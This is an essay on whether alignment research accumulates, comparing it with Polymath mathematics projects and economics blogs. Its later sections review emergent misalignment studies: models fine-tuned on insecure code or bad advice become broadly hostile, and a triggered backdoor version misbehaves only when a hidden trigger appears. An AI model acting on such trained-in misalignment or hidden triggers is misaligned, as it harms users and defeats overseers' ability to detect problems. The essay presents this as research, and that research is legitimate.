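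The AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and importance and tended to focus on minor flaws. If Shah is right, forum commenters have nearly the opposite habits, so the two might complement each other well. But AAAI's papers mostly follow established conventions, and the survey measured opinions, not how many of the reported errors were real. A model that finds a wrong sign in a proof may not detect that a definition fails to distinguish losing a goal from losing power.

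In 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR used a model to comment on reviews. It checked more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews for vague or unprofessional remarks and for complaints already answered in the paper, then sent private suggestions to the reviewers. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. This may be the more useful result for a small field, since it improves the work of reviewers who have already agreed to help.

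The Alignment Journal's team ranks finding reviewers first among its planned uses of AI. In a survey the team cites, 75% of editors named recruiting reviewers as the hardest part of the job. A model can suggest somebody in economics or statistics who is unknown to alignment researchers, and a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of an editor's time. The team also plans to give reviewers an AI report on each paper, but only after they submit their own reviews, so that the report doesn't influence them.

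## What online collaboration in mathematics and economics shows

Mathematicians have proved a hard theorem in the comments on a blog, and economists have used blogs to argue over mistakes in an influential paper within days of learning about them. Informal posts may therefore be able to build on one another well enough by themselves, though many schemes for reviewing alignment theory move it from the forums into journals or proceedings.

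### A proof in the comments

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem by commenting on it. Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* quotes most of the proposal. Gowers thought a crowd would have more luck and more knowledge than one person. For example, one mathematician might spend weeks on a lemma that another already knows to be false.

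In his rules, Gowers asked for short comments that others could build on, and he welcomed half-formed ideas. Participants were not supposed to go away for two weeks and come back with polished work unless the others agreed. They would publish any result under a shared pseudonym with a link to the whole discussion, so anyone could see who had contributed what. Gowers expected this public record to remove the usual reason for secrecy, because people with good ideas would worry that someone else might post them first.

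He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about strings of digits. Take a template such as 1x2x and replace both x's with 1, then 2, then 3. The results, 1121, 1222 and 1323, form a line. If $c_{n,k}$ is the size of the largest collection of strings of length $n$, written with $k$ different digits, that contains no line, the theorem says that

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{c_{n,k}}{k^n}=0.$$

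Even a tiny fraction of the strings must contain a line if the strings are long enough. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof used advanced tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for the case of three digits, and started the discussion with a strategy and 38 observations.

On 10 March, 37 days after the discussion opened, he announced that he was confident they had a proof, and that it worked for any number of digits. According to Nielsen's *Introduction to the Polymath Project and “Density Hales-Jewett and Moser Numbers”*, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, or 170,000 words. Turning the comments into a paper took until October. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* attributed the delay partly to the argument being scattered across hundreds of comments.

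### From 70 million to 246

Gowers called the experiment the Polymath Project, and other Polymath projects followed. The eighth started from a result by Yitang Zhang, who proved in May 2013 that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes differ by at most 70 million. Nobody had previously proved any fixed limit without assuming an unproved conjecture.

Zhang's argument uses patterns of whole numbers. The pattern (0, 2, 4) doesn't work, because one of the numbers $n$, $n+2$ and $n+4$ is always divisible by 3. The pattern (0, 2, 6) avoids this problem for every prime, so mathematicians call it admissible. Zhang showed that if you slide an admissible pattern with enough entries along the number line, at least two of its entries will land on primes infinitely often, and those primes can't be further apart than the pattern is wide. He needed 3.5 million entries, which he could fit into a width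 of 70 million.

Anyone could therefore lower the limit by finding a narrower pattern or by showing that fewer entries were enough. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects participants' accounts of how they did both. Three groups improved and combined Zhang's estimates of how evenly the primes are spread. A fourth worked out how many entries a pattern needed, and a fifth searched for the narrowest pattern of that size. Whenever one group made progress, the next recalculated, and for several weeks the limit fell almost daily.

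| Date | Limit on the gap | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| End of May 2013 | 59,470,640 | Small improvements by readers, before there was a formal project |
| June 2013 | About 280,000 | The group corrected and used a preprint by János Pintz |
| End of June 2013 | Under 7,000 | Better estimates and narrower patterns |
| Summer 2013 | 4,680 | The end of the project's first phase |
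| Autumn 2013 | 600 | James Maynard, working separately, found a simpler method |
| Spring 2014 | 246 | The group, now including Maynard, improved his method |

The group was very good at improving Zhang's method, but Maynard found a better one on his own. He had read some of the project's posts while studying Zhang's work and had deliberately avoided competing with it. His approach didn't need the new estimates of how primes are distributed, the hardest part of the group's work. Terence Tao, who led the project, had independently begun to reach similar conclusions.

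The project also gave people a reason to publish small improvements, and forum authors often lack one. Philippe Michel and three colleagues had a better version of one of Zhang's estimates. Michel thought that without the project they would never have dared to publish something so technical and would probably have forgotten it.

### Projects that stalled

For the project's fifth anniversary, Ball (2014, *Strength in numbers*) asked Gil Kalai, who had helped run it, how the first nine attempts had gone. Kalai thought the fourth and seventh had led to interesting results and the third and fifth to interesting approaches. He said the second, sixth and ninth "did not get much off the ground".

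Tao told Ball that projects seemed to fail when they needed a new idea. The participants would assemble the known techniques, work out why none of them solved the problem, make a few speculative suggestions and get stuck. He also thought a project needed an active leader, because the first burst of comments could die away quickly, and that few people were willing to lead one.

A project that gets stuck in this way may still produce something that others can use. One researcher, with permission, used ideas from the stalled seventh project in a separate paper. Work on the fifth contributed to Tao's 2015 proof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to the HLF Foundation's *Doing maths on the internet*. In the ninth, Gowers hoped to show that three statements were false, as a step towards solving a famous problem about the limits of computation. Pavel Pudlák proved that one of them was true,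 which seemed to rule out the approach. Gowers wrote that it was better to know this than to keep chasing a fantasy.

Readers of alignment posts could leave the same kind of record by explaining clearly why an approach fails, as the Alignment Research Center did for entries to its contest on eliciting latent knowledge.

### Who did the work

Although anyone could join the first project, six professional mathematicians did most of the work, according to Scientific American. *A collaborative path to scientific discovery* (Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues, 2021) studied five projects that led to refereed publications, each with 57 to 199 contributors. In four of them, the most active 10% wrote about 80% of the posts.

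Occasional contributors still mattered. Gargiulo and colleagues counted a post as innovative if it introduced mathematical terms that later posts also used. By this measure, the most active people produced more innovation than expected in three of the five projects, while occasional contributors did so in the fifth Polymath project. The measure tracks vocabulary and doesn't show whether an idea was right. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that almost everyone in the first Polymath project contributed something influential, though a few people wrote most of the comments.

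A handful of authors write much of the theory on the forums, but activity in successful Polymath projects was also very concentrated. Concentration alone is therefore not a sign that a field has failed to build on itself. However, the small groups in mathematics were working on the same problem, while a handful of prolific alignment theorists may each be working on a separate one.

Participants may also not know at the time which contributions will matter. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues tested whether applied mathematics graduate students could pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. Software did about as well as the students, and better than simple baselines, but the task was hard for both. If specialists in a related field have trouble spotting progress in mathematics, votes in a post's first few days are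 probably a poor guide to progress in alignment.

### A page for every problem

The mathematician Thomas Bloom built a website that lists problems Erdős posed across many papers. Each problem has its own page with its status, references and a comment section. Unlike Polymath, the site doesn't require anyone to gather a crowd around one problem. People can work on any problem, and later visitors can see what they found.

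In a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke reported that the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open at the end of October 2025. They thought the site had made it much easier to identify and solve problems, but mathematicians had still wasted effort on some that were already solved. In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional had searched the internet for a solution and found none. Sawhney and Sellke used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to find published solutions to ten problems that the site hadn't marked as solved, and partial results on ten more.

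An OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. Bloom replied publicly that the model had only found papers he didn't know about. He could correct the claim easily because each problem had a page that stated its status. Alignment theorists have no comparable place to look up whether anyone has answered the power-strip objection to trellis goals.

AI has also contributed proofs. Tao described on his blog how commenters solved problem 1026, which Erdős had posed ambiguously in 1975. One commenter proposed a precise version. Suppose you have a list of positive numbers that add up to 1, and pick out some of them, in order, so that they only rise or only fall. How large a sum can you always get? Late in 2025 another participant used an AI system called Aristotle to prove that with $k^2$ numbers you can always get at least $1/k$. Aristotle wrote its proof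 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Others then connected the question to a useful existing result about packing squares.

Lean can check a proof of a precise version of an Erdős problem, but people still have to decide whether that version captures what Erdős meant. Alignment theorists face the same difficulty with their definitions.

### The spreadsheet

Economists had a less organised but well-documented success. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that the economies of advanced countries with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year, while those of less indebted countries had grown. Politicians used the paper to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, couldn't reproduce the figure, so he asked for the spreadsheet, and Reinhart sent it.

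In April 2013 Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin published a working paper with three objections. A formula in the spreadsheet left out five countries. Reinhart and Rogoff had omitted some years of available data, and they gave each country the same weight however long it had been deeply in debt. One year in New Zealand, when output fell by 7.6%, therefore counted as much as 19 years in Britain. After correcting all three problems, Herndon and his colleagues found that growth in countries with high debt averaged 2.2%.

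The economist Mike Konczal explained the paper on his blog, and the argument spread within a day. Reinhart and Rogoff soon admitted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting and their broader conclusion. Arindrajit Dube then published a new analysis on Konczal's blog, in which high debt was more closely related to a country's past growth than to its later growth. This suggested that slow growth might cause debt, rather than the other way round. The journal version of the original critique appeared months later.

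Herndon needed the spreadsheet to find the error, but blogs let people examine and extend his criticism while politicians were still citing the original paper. Economists could agree on what the formula had left out because they could rerun it, but they still disagreed about whether debt slows growth.

Economists now check papers more systematically. Abel Brodeur and colleagues at the Institute for Replication organised checks of 110 papers in economics and political science. In 2024 they reported that they could reproduce the published results of more than 85% of the papers from the original data and code, and that about a quarter of the 110 contained coding errors. These checks depend on authors sharing data and code that others can run.

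### The conditions, compared with the forums

Andrew Sutherland, who joined the primes project from outside the field, thought it had worked because the problem was famous, progress was easy to measure, the work split into parts, and Tao was an extremely capable leader, though he didn't claim that every project needed all four. Comparing the other cases suggests five conditions for success, which alignment forums meet to different degrees.

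Gowers had contributors work on one problem, which he chose before inviting them. He thought nobody would share good ideas about the most famous problems or bother with very minor ones. His rules allowed people to mention a different approach, but asked them not to pursue it there without the group's agreement. On the forums, a different approach such as "Ivy Preferences" can simply get its own post. Eliciting latent knowledge and the shutdown button were the forum problems closest to Gowers's model, and they are also two of the best examples of theorists building on one another.

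Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof works, and the primes project also had a single number that everyone wanted to lower. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a dataset from a programme that has invited people to work together on unsolved problems since 2016. The dataset labels posts by what they contributed, such as a question, some progress or a mistaken proof. These labels depend on a shared goal, because nearly all of them refer to a particular result. Many forum frameworks have no such result, so a reader can't say whether a comment under "Trellis Goals" is progress without first deciding what the framework is supposed to achieve.

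**A moderator who works on the problem.** Tao set aside a long research project of his own while he organised the primes work, wrote explanations of Zhang's proof and drew people into particular parts of it. Forum moderators decide what appears and what gets prominence, but coordinating research on a framework isn't their job. The framework's author could do this, but she would have to spend months helping others repair her idea and might be reluctant to let them replace it.

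In Polymath projects, a leader usually opened a new thread after roughly a hundred comments and began it with a summary of progress, so people didn't have to read every comment. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum have had newsletters and annual surveys, but these cover the whole field. A summary of one problem, written by someone following it, would be more useful to a person about to start work on it.

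The draft of the primes group's final paper was 163 pages long, and no participant had needed to understand all of it during the research. Emmanuel Kowalski checked it line by line and found one minor mathematical mistake, and the referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a similar paper without a leader like Tao could have serious problems, because its authors might not understand how the parts fit together. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper on natural latents partly serves as a final paper for alignment theory, but most frameworks have no equivalent.

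Even when an online collaboration produces a paper, its contributors may struggle to get credit for it. Maynard and Pace Nielsen, who both lacked permanent positions when they contributed, warned that hiring or tenure committees might not give much credit for work under a shared pseudonym. Alignment researchers living on short grants would have similar reasons to hesitate before joining such a project.

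Herndon's correction of Reinhart and Rogoff met only some of these conditions. Nobody organised it or wrote regular summaries, but the critics had the spreadsheet and a result to reproduce. Finding a mistake may therefore require much less organisation than building a proof together.

### Is mathematics just easier to check?

A defender of forum theory can reply that this evidence shows only that mathematics is easy to check. Two mathematicians who disagree about a lemma can look for the faulty step, but alignment researchers lack shared foundations, and moderators can't create them by posting summaries.

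The reply is fairly strong. Every project that finished with a proof had a shared test, so we can't tell how well the other conditions would have worked without one. The debt dispute supports the reply too, since economists quickly agreed about the spreadsheet but not about the causes of slow growth. Polymath also mostly tackled specific problems. Kalai told Ball he would like to see a Polymath project devoted to building a theory, which is much closer to alignment theorists' work. Gowers distinguished his proposal from the *n*-Category Café, a blog where mathematicians work together on a whole research programme, but he called the blog an excellent example of collaborative mathematics. Collaboration therefore doesn't always need a single problem, though the blog's contributors could still check one another's proofs.

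Some alignment theory is easier to check than the rest, though. Difficulty of checking is a much weaker excuse for neglecting the five conditions for a shutdown button, or theorems about natural latents, than for failing to agree on what "goal-directedness" means.

Someone could test how much the missing conditions matter by running an open project on the shutdown problem. The problem's five conditions would serve as a shared test, and contributors would try to find a proposal that meets them or prove that none can under stated assumptions. An organiser would summarise the discussion every hundred comments and list failed proposals with the reason for each, including the robot that cuts its own wire. If theorists contributed and used the results, a lack of organisation was probably holding them back. If they mostly argued about whether the five conditions were the right ones, the lack of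 shared foundations would be the better explanation.

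## Whether the turn to experiments after 2022 answers the criticism

Mathematicians and economists could build on one another's informal work partly because they had a proof or a spreadsheet to check. Many alignment researchers now run experiments instead of writing frameworks, using language models that people outside the big companies can retrain and query. If people neglected the old frameworks mainly because nobody could check them, researchers should be more likely to build on these experiments.

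### How much has changed

Nobody seems to have published a count of Alignment Forum posts by kind. Kirchner and colleagues stopped collecting data in March 2022, when theory mostly went to the forum and applied work to arXiv. *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), written later that year by a member of LessWrong's team, gives some figures, but they cover AI posts of every sort. In 2021 none of the site's six main topics had more than 30% of the posts. From April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, AI posts multiplied while most other topics stayed level, and the front page was often almost entirely about AI. The writer's impression was that many people had just become frightened of AI and were working out what they thought.

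Better figures exist for conference papers. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by subject to examine how little safety research deals with harm to Black people. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%.

Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell because the number of other safety papers grew, while the number on agent foundations stayed roughly the same. The conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020, of which about 35 were on safety, including about six on agent foundations. In 2025 they accepted 20,160, of which about 1,290 were on safety, including about eight on agent foundations. With only about six papers in 2020, theorists seem to have hardly used these conferences even then, so the figures are a poor guide to what happened on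 the forum.

Arb Research's annual survey, which includes posts, had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The compilers also searched more thoroughly over that time, however, and they estimate that the field grows only about 20% a year. The 2025 edition lists 44 outputs on sparse coding, the method behind sparse autoencoders, and 33 on reverse-engineering networks. The compilers say the agendas on their list have become "less charisma-based" and more about types of solution, which suggests that fewer depend on one well-known author.

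### Why more people run experiments

Usable models are the obvious cause of the turn to experiments. The LessWrong essay dated the surge in AI posts to the spring when Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, an image generator. But Yudkowsky also published two despairing essays about humanity's chances in those months, so alarm may have mattered as much as the new models, and alarm doesn't particularly lead to experiments.

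The essay also credited new training programmes, naming SERI MATS (now MATS) and Refine. These programmes encouraged different kinds of work. Adam Shimi set up Refine to produce new conceptual agendas. MATS now lists its participants' research on its website with authors, dates and a space for citations, as a university department would. Participants who want to appear there have a reason to write a paper, and running an experiment is usually the quickest way to produce one.

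Laboratories have hired many of the people who might otherwise have written for the forums. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind and 13 from OpenAI. Companies can publish on their own sites, so forum posts often announce or discuss work published elsewhere. For example, in its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both forums, attributed much of LessWrong's discussion of emergent misalignment to high-profile releases from frontier laboratories. Nobody has tried to measure how much each of these causes contributed.

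### What the operators want the Alignment Forum to be

In 2022 some people suggested moving all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum. The LessWrong essay rejected the idea because the forum was meant for especially good work, which researchers could link to professionally without having to explain the stranger subjects on LessWrong. Its writer thought it plausible, though, that the world needed a new tool.

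The following year a user complained that it was odd to expect people to read the Sequences before they could post about mechanistic interpretability. One of the operators replied that the Alignment Forum was never supposed to be the central place for alignment discussion, and that it dated from a time when basically everyone in the field had read the Sequences. The operator rather wished that alignment researchers had somewhere else to go, and expected to make changes within months, perhaps renaming the forum, starting a broader one, or closing it and letting others fill the gap.

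None of this seems to have happened. Lightcone still listed the Alignment Forum among its projects in its 2025 appeal, where it asked for about $2 million to get through 2026 and warned that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. In 2026 the Alignment Journal announced its editors on the forum.

The appeal also repeated an older claim that the forum had made alignment much easier to learn. According to that claim, learning it from public material in 2017 was basically impossible or took more than 200 hours, but by 2020 a newcomer could do it in 20 to 30 hours with the best posts. Even if those estimates are right, they concern teaching, and people can be taught a framework that nobody ever extends. The appeal acknowledged that the past year had not produced much "qualitatively new interesting evidence" on whether LessWrong causes intellectual progress, and that anyone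 the previous decade's ideas had failed to convince would probably stay unconvinced.

### Emergent misalignment, from 2025 to 2026

The best case for the experimenters is probably emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave in general. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that GPT-4o did this after they trained it on insecure code. Their abstract, which Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog that month, also mentioned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model anyone can download and retrain. By the end of November, Arb Research had listed 17 outputs on the subject.

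The original paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, included two useful checks. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model didn't become misaligned, so the code alone wasn't the cause. When the training data contained insecure code only after a particular trigger, the model misbehaved only when it saw the trigger, so someone who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem. The researchers called a full explanation "an open challenge for future work".

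A version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). According to a Japanese summary by Nature Asia (2026), GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before the training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. The retrained model gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about a fifth of the time, while the original model never did.

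Other teams had meanwhile produced new training data, including bad advice about extreme sports from Edward Turner (not Alex Turner) and colleagues. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, offered a partial explanation. Models can learn to behave badly on only one subject, but general misbehaviour is more stable and more efficient, meaning roughly that training reaches it with a smaller change to the model. The abstract also cites a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the original result, so whatever frameworks they were using didn't help much. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) then found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards, which suggests some of the pattern was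 already there.

The challenges came in the summer of 2026. *Position* (2026), whose full title asks for "stronger evidence" in this kind of research, describes training models on two harmless datasets, one about aesthetic preferences and the other about scatological ones. The researchers asked each model eight questions, 150 times each, and found that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned after training on the first dataset and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after the second. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code, so malicious data may not be necessary to produce misalignment.

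*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* had called emergent misalignment robust. In July, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it "considerably more brittle" than earlier work implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. After the researchers normalised the data without changing its meaning, they could push models back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Edward Turner's team had reported internal signals that warned of the change, but the researchers found these only some of the time.

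*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (August 2026) put eight examples of bad advice into the prompt, without any training. When the examples looked like the assistant's own earlier answers, 32.4% of scored answers to new questions were misaligned for financial advice and 33.8% for sports. When the same text appeared as documents, the figures were 0.7% and 1.0%. These results come from ten fresh sets of examples for each subject, which the team drew because it had originally used a single set.

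This result fits the simulators framework quite well. If a model infers what sort of character it is writing as, bad answers from the assistant are evidence that the assistant is a bad character, while documents containing the same advice are not. The security class in the first paper fits for the same reason. The harmless datasets fit less well, unless unusual tastes also suggest a bad character, and an explanation broad enough to cover them becomes hard to falsify.

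### The same model at 2.4%, 4% or 10%

Researchers agree more on what "emergent misalignment" refers to than on how to measure it. They usually ask a second language model to score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30, but the rules for incoherent answers differ. *Position* required a coherence score above 50, while *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) excluded only answers with coherence below 30. For its primary measure, the team that put bad advice in the prompt kept every answer in the total and counted the filtered ones as not misaligned, because otherwise the total would depend on how many incoherent answers each condition produced.

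Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Of these, 600 score above 50 for coherence, and 24 of those are misaligned. Another 200 score between 30 and 50, and 56 of those are misaligned. The remaining 200 are gibberish.

| Rule | Answers in the total | Misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep coherence above 50, as in *Position* | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Drop coherence below 30, as in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* | 800 | 80 | 10% |
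| Keep all, count those at 50 or below as not misaligned, similar to *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* | 1,000 | 24 | 2.4% |

Readers who compare rates across papers without reading the appendices could easily mistake a difference in rules for a difference in models. This problem is similar to the one with "corrigible", but milder and easier to fix, because each team stated its rule and could recalculate its figures using another team's rule.

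*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, tested eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and concluded that a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions. Models with similar rates often misbehaved in different ways, and a low rate could hide a large change in one behaviour. The paper found no clear relationship with model size. It also warned that its error estimates don't cover variation between training runs.

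There is still no agreed explanation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) is a reasonable next step. It compares three models, trained on medical, financial and sports advice, which gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. For nine of ten held-out pairs, bad answers written by the medical model also became relatively more likely in the other two. That suggests the three kinds of training push models in a similar direction, though ten pairs from one model is a small sample.

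### Why this line of work accumulated

Within 21 months, people had extended this finding, run tests that could have refuted it, and disputed it in print. It took almost as long for Wentworth's Telephone Theorem to get one complete proof. The later teams reused the first paper's questions and scoring scale, along with public datasets of bad advice, so they could tell whether they were getting the same effect.

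They also wrote papers, which have to explain how they relate to earlier ones. Posts don't have to, and a commenter on the 2022 LessWrong essay said most didn't cite related work. When a post looked familiar, the commenter couldn't tell whether the author had something new to add, wanted to explain an old idea better, or was reinventing it, and normally gave up on the post. An experimental post with no references would be no easier to connect to earlier work than "Ivy Preferences".

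Emergent misalignment is also an unusually popular subject, so using it as an example probably makes experiments look better than they are on average. The Alignment Journal's founders have written that feedback on preprints, technical reports and forum posts is "extremely uneven and illegible", and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. A modest interpretability result with 30 karma may get as little attention as a modest framework. Nobody has traced a random sample of experimental posts to check this.

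### Repaired, or replaced

Most of the exchange about emergent misalignment took place in preprints, at a conference and in a journal, with some discussion on LessWrong. This is a problem for the optimistic view that the forum community repaired itself by learning to run experiments that build on one another. The forums may have helped to train and interest the people involved, which is worth something, but the critics were complaining about what happens to ideas that appear as posts.

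On a pessimistic reading, experimenters left the old frameworks behind without settling them. Shard theory is a fair example, since its proponents moved on to steering and other methods after one weak test. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report on eliciting latent knowledge, has said she is quite sceptical of most theoretical alignment research she has seen. She tends to be more excited about researchers who run machine-learning experiments, provided they share her view of the problem. The main theory she was excited about was the Alignment Research Center's, and she pointed out that its founder is her husband. Someone replied that it was strange not to be excited about theory, because theorists had established the whole problem and the arguments for why it is hard. Both can be right, because a line of theory can be essential at the start and unproductive later.

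The evidence that theory shrank in absolute terms is weak. In 2025 natural abstractions and Kosoy's learning theory were still on the main list in Arb Research's survey, not in its graveyard, with five and three people named respectively. The survey also quotes a theorist who had felt research partnerships drifting apart for a decade. In the spring of 2025, after conversations with Scott Garrabrant and other colleagues, it seemed to this theorist that they had "arrived at a shared space". This is one person's impression, but it is evidence against abandonment. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August 2026 that Resolution, which wants to combine automated research with deep theoretical understanding, had raised $160 million and merged with Timaeus. It is too early to know how much of that money will go to theory.

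Wentworth's 2024 complaint that experimenters choose tractable problems has more support. Arb Research guessed how difficult a version of alignment each agenda is meant for, and labelled data filtering, sparse coding and the monitoring of models' written reasoning "average". Its "worst case" includes widespread power-seeking and systems that deceive people without any practice, which much of the older theory was about. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, so problems that can be scored automatically get most of the attention. Cotra, who otherwise preferred experiments, thought there was much less good empirical work than there could be, partly because many of the people doing it didn't share her view of the problem and worked on difficulties she considered less central.

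Emergent misalignment is also open to this objection. The models in these studies became hostile after researchers retrained them or showed them bad examples, and they mostly showed this hostility to anyone who asked. The results surprised experts, so the experiments can't have been merely easy, but they reveal much more about how training generalises than about a capable system that hides its aims. The Alignment Journal's editors seem to want to correct this imbalance. They welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced systems, but they reject without review evaluations that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance. They also reject without review interpretability results that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

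One old framework did become widely accepted, but in a way that should bother both sides. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at an essay that Paul Christiano published in 2016. Christiano argued that people might build very capable AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, that nobody would know how to align it, and that researchers should therefore study this case first. Morgan S thinks this became more or less the field's standard way of thinking, "even if people forgot the original arguments". Christiano's conclusion depended on the possibility that no fundamentally new ideas would be needed. The progress of language models has since made that look much more plausible, but experimenters who take it for granted have not tested it, and a newcomer who starts from their papers may never learn that it was an assumption.
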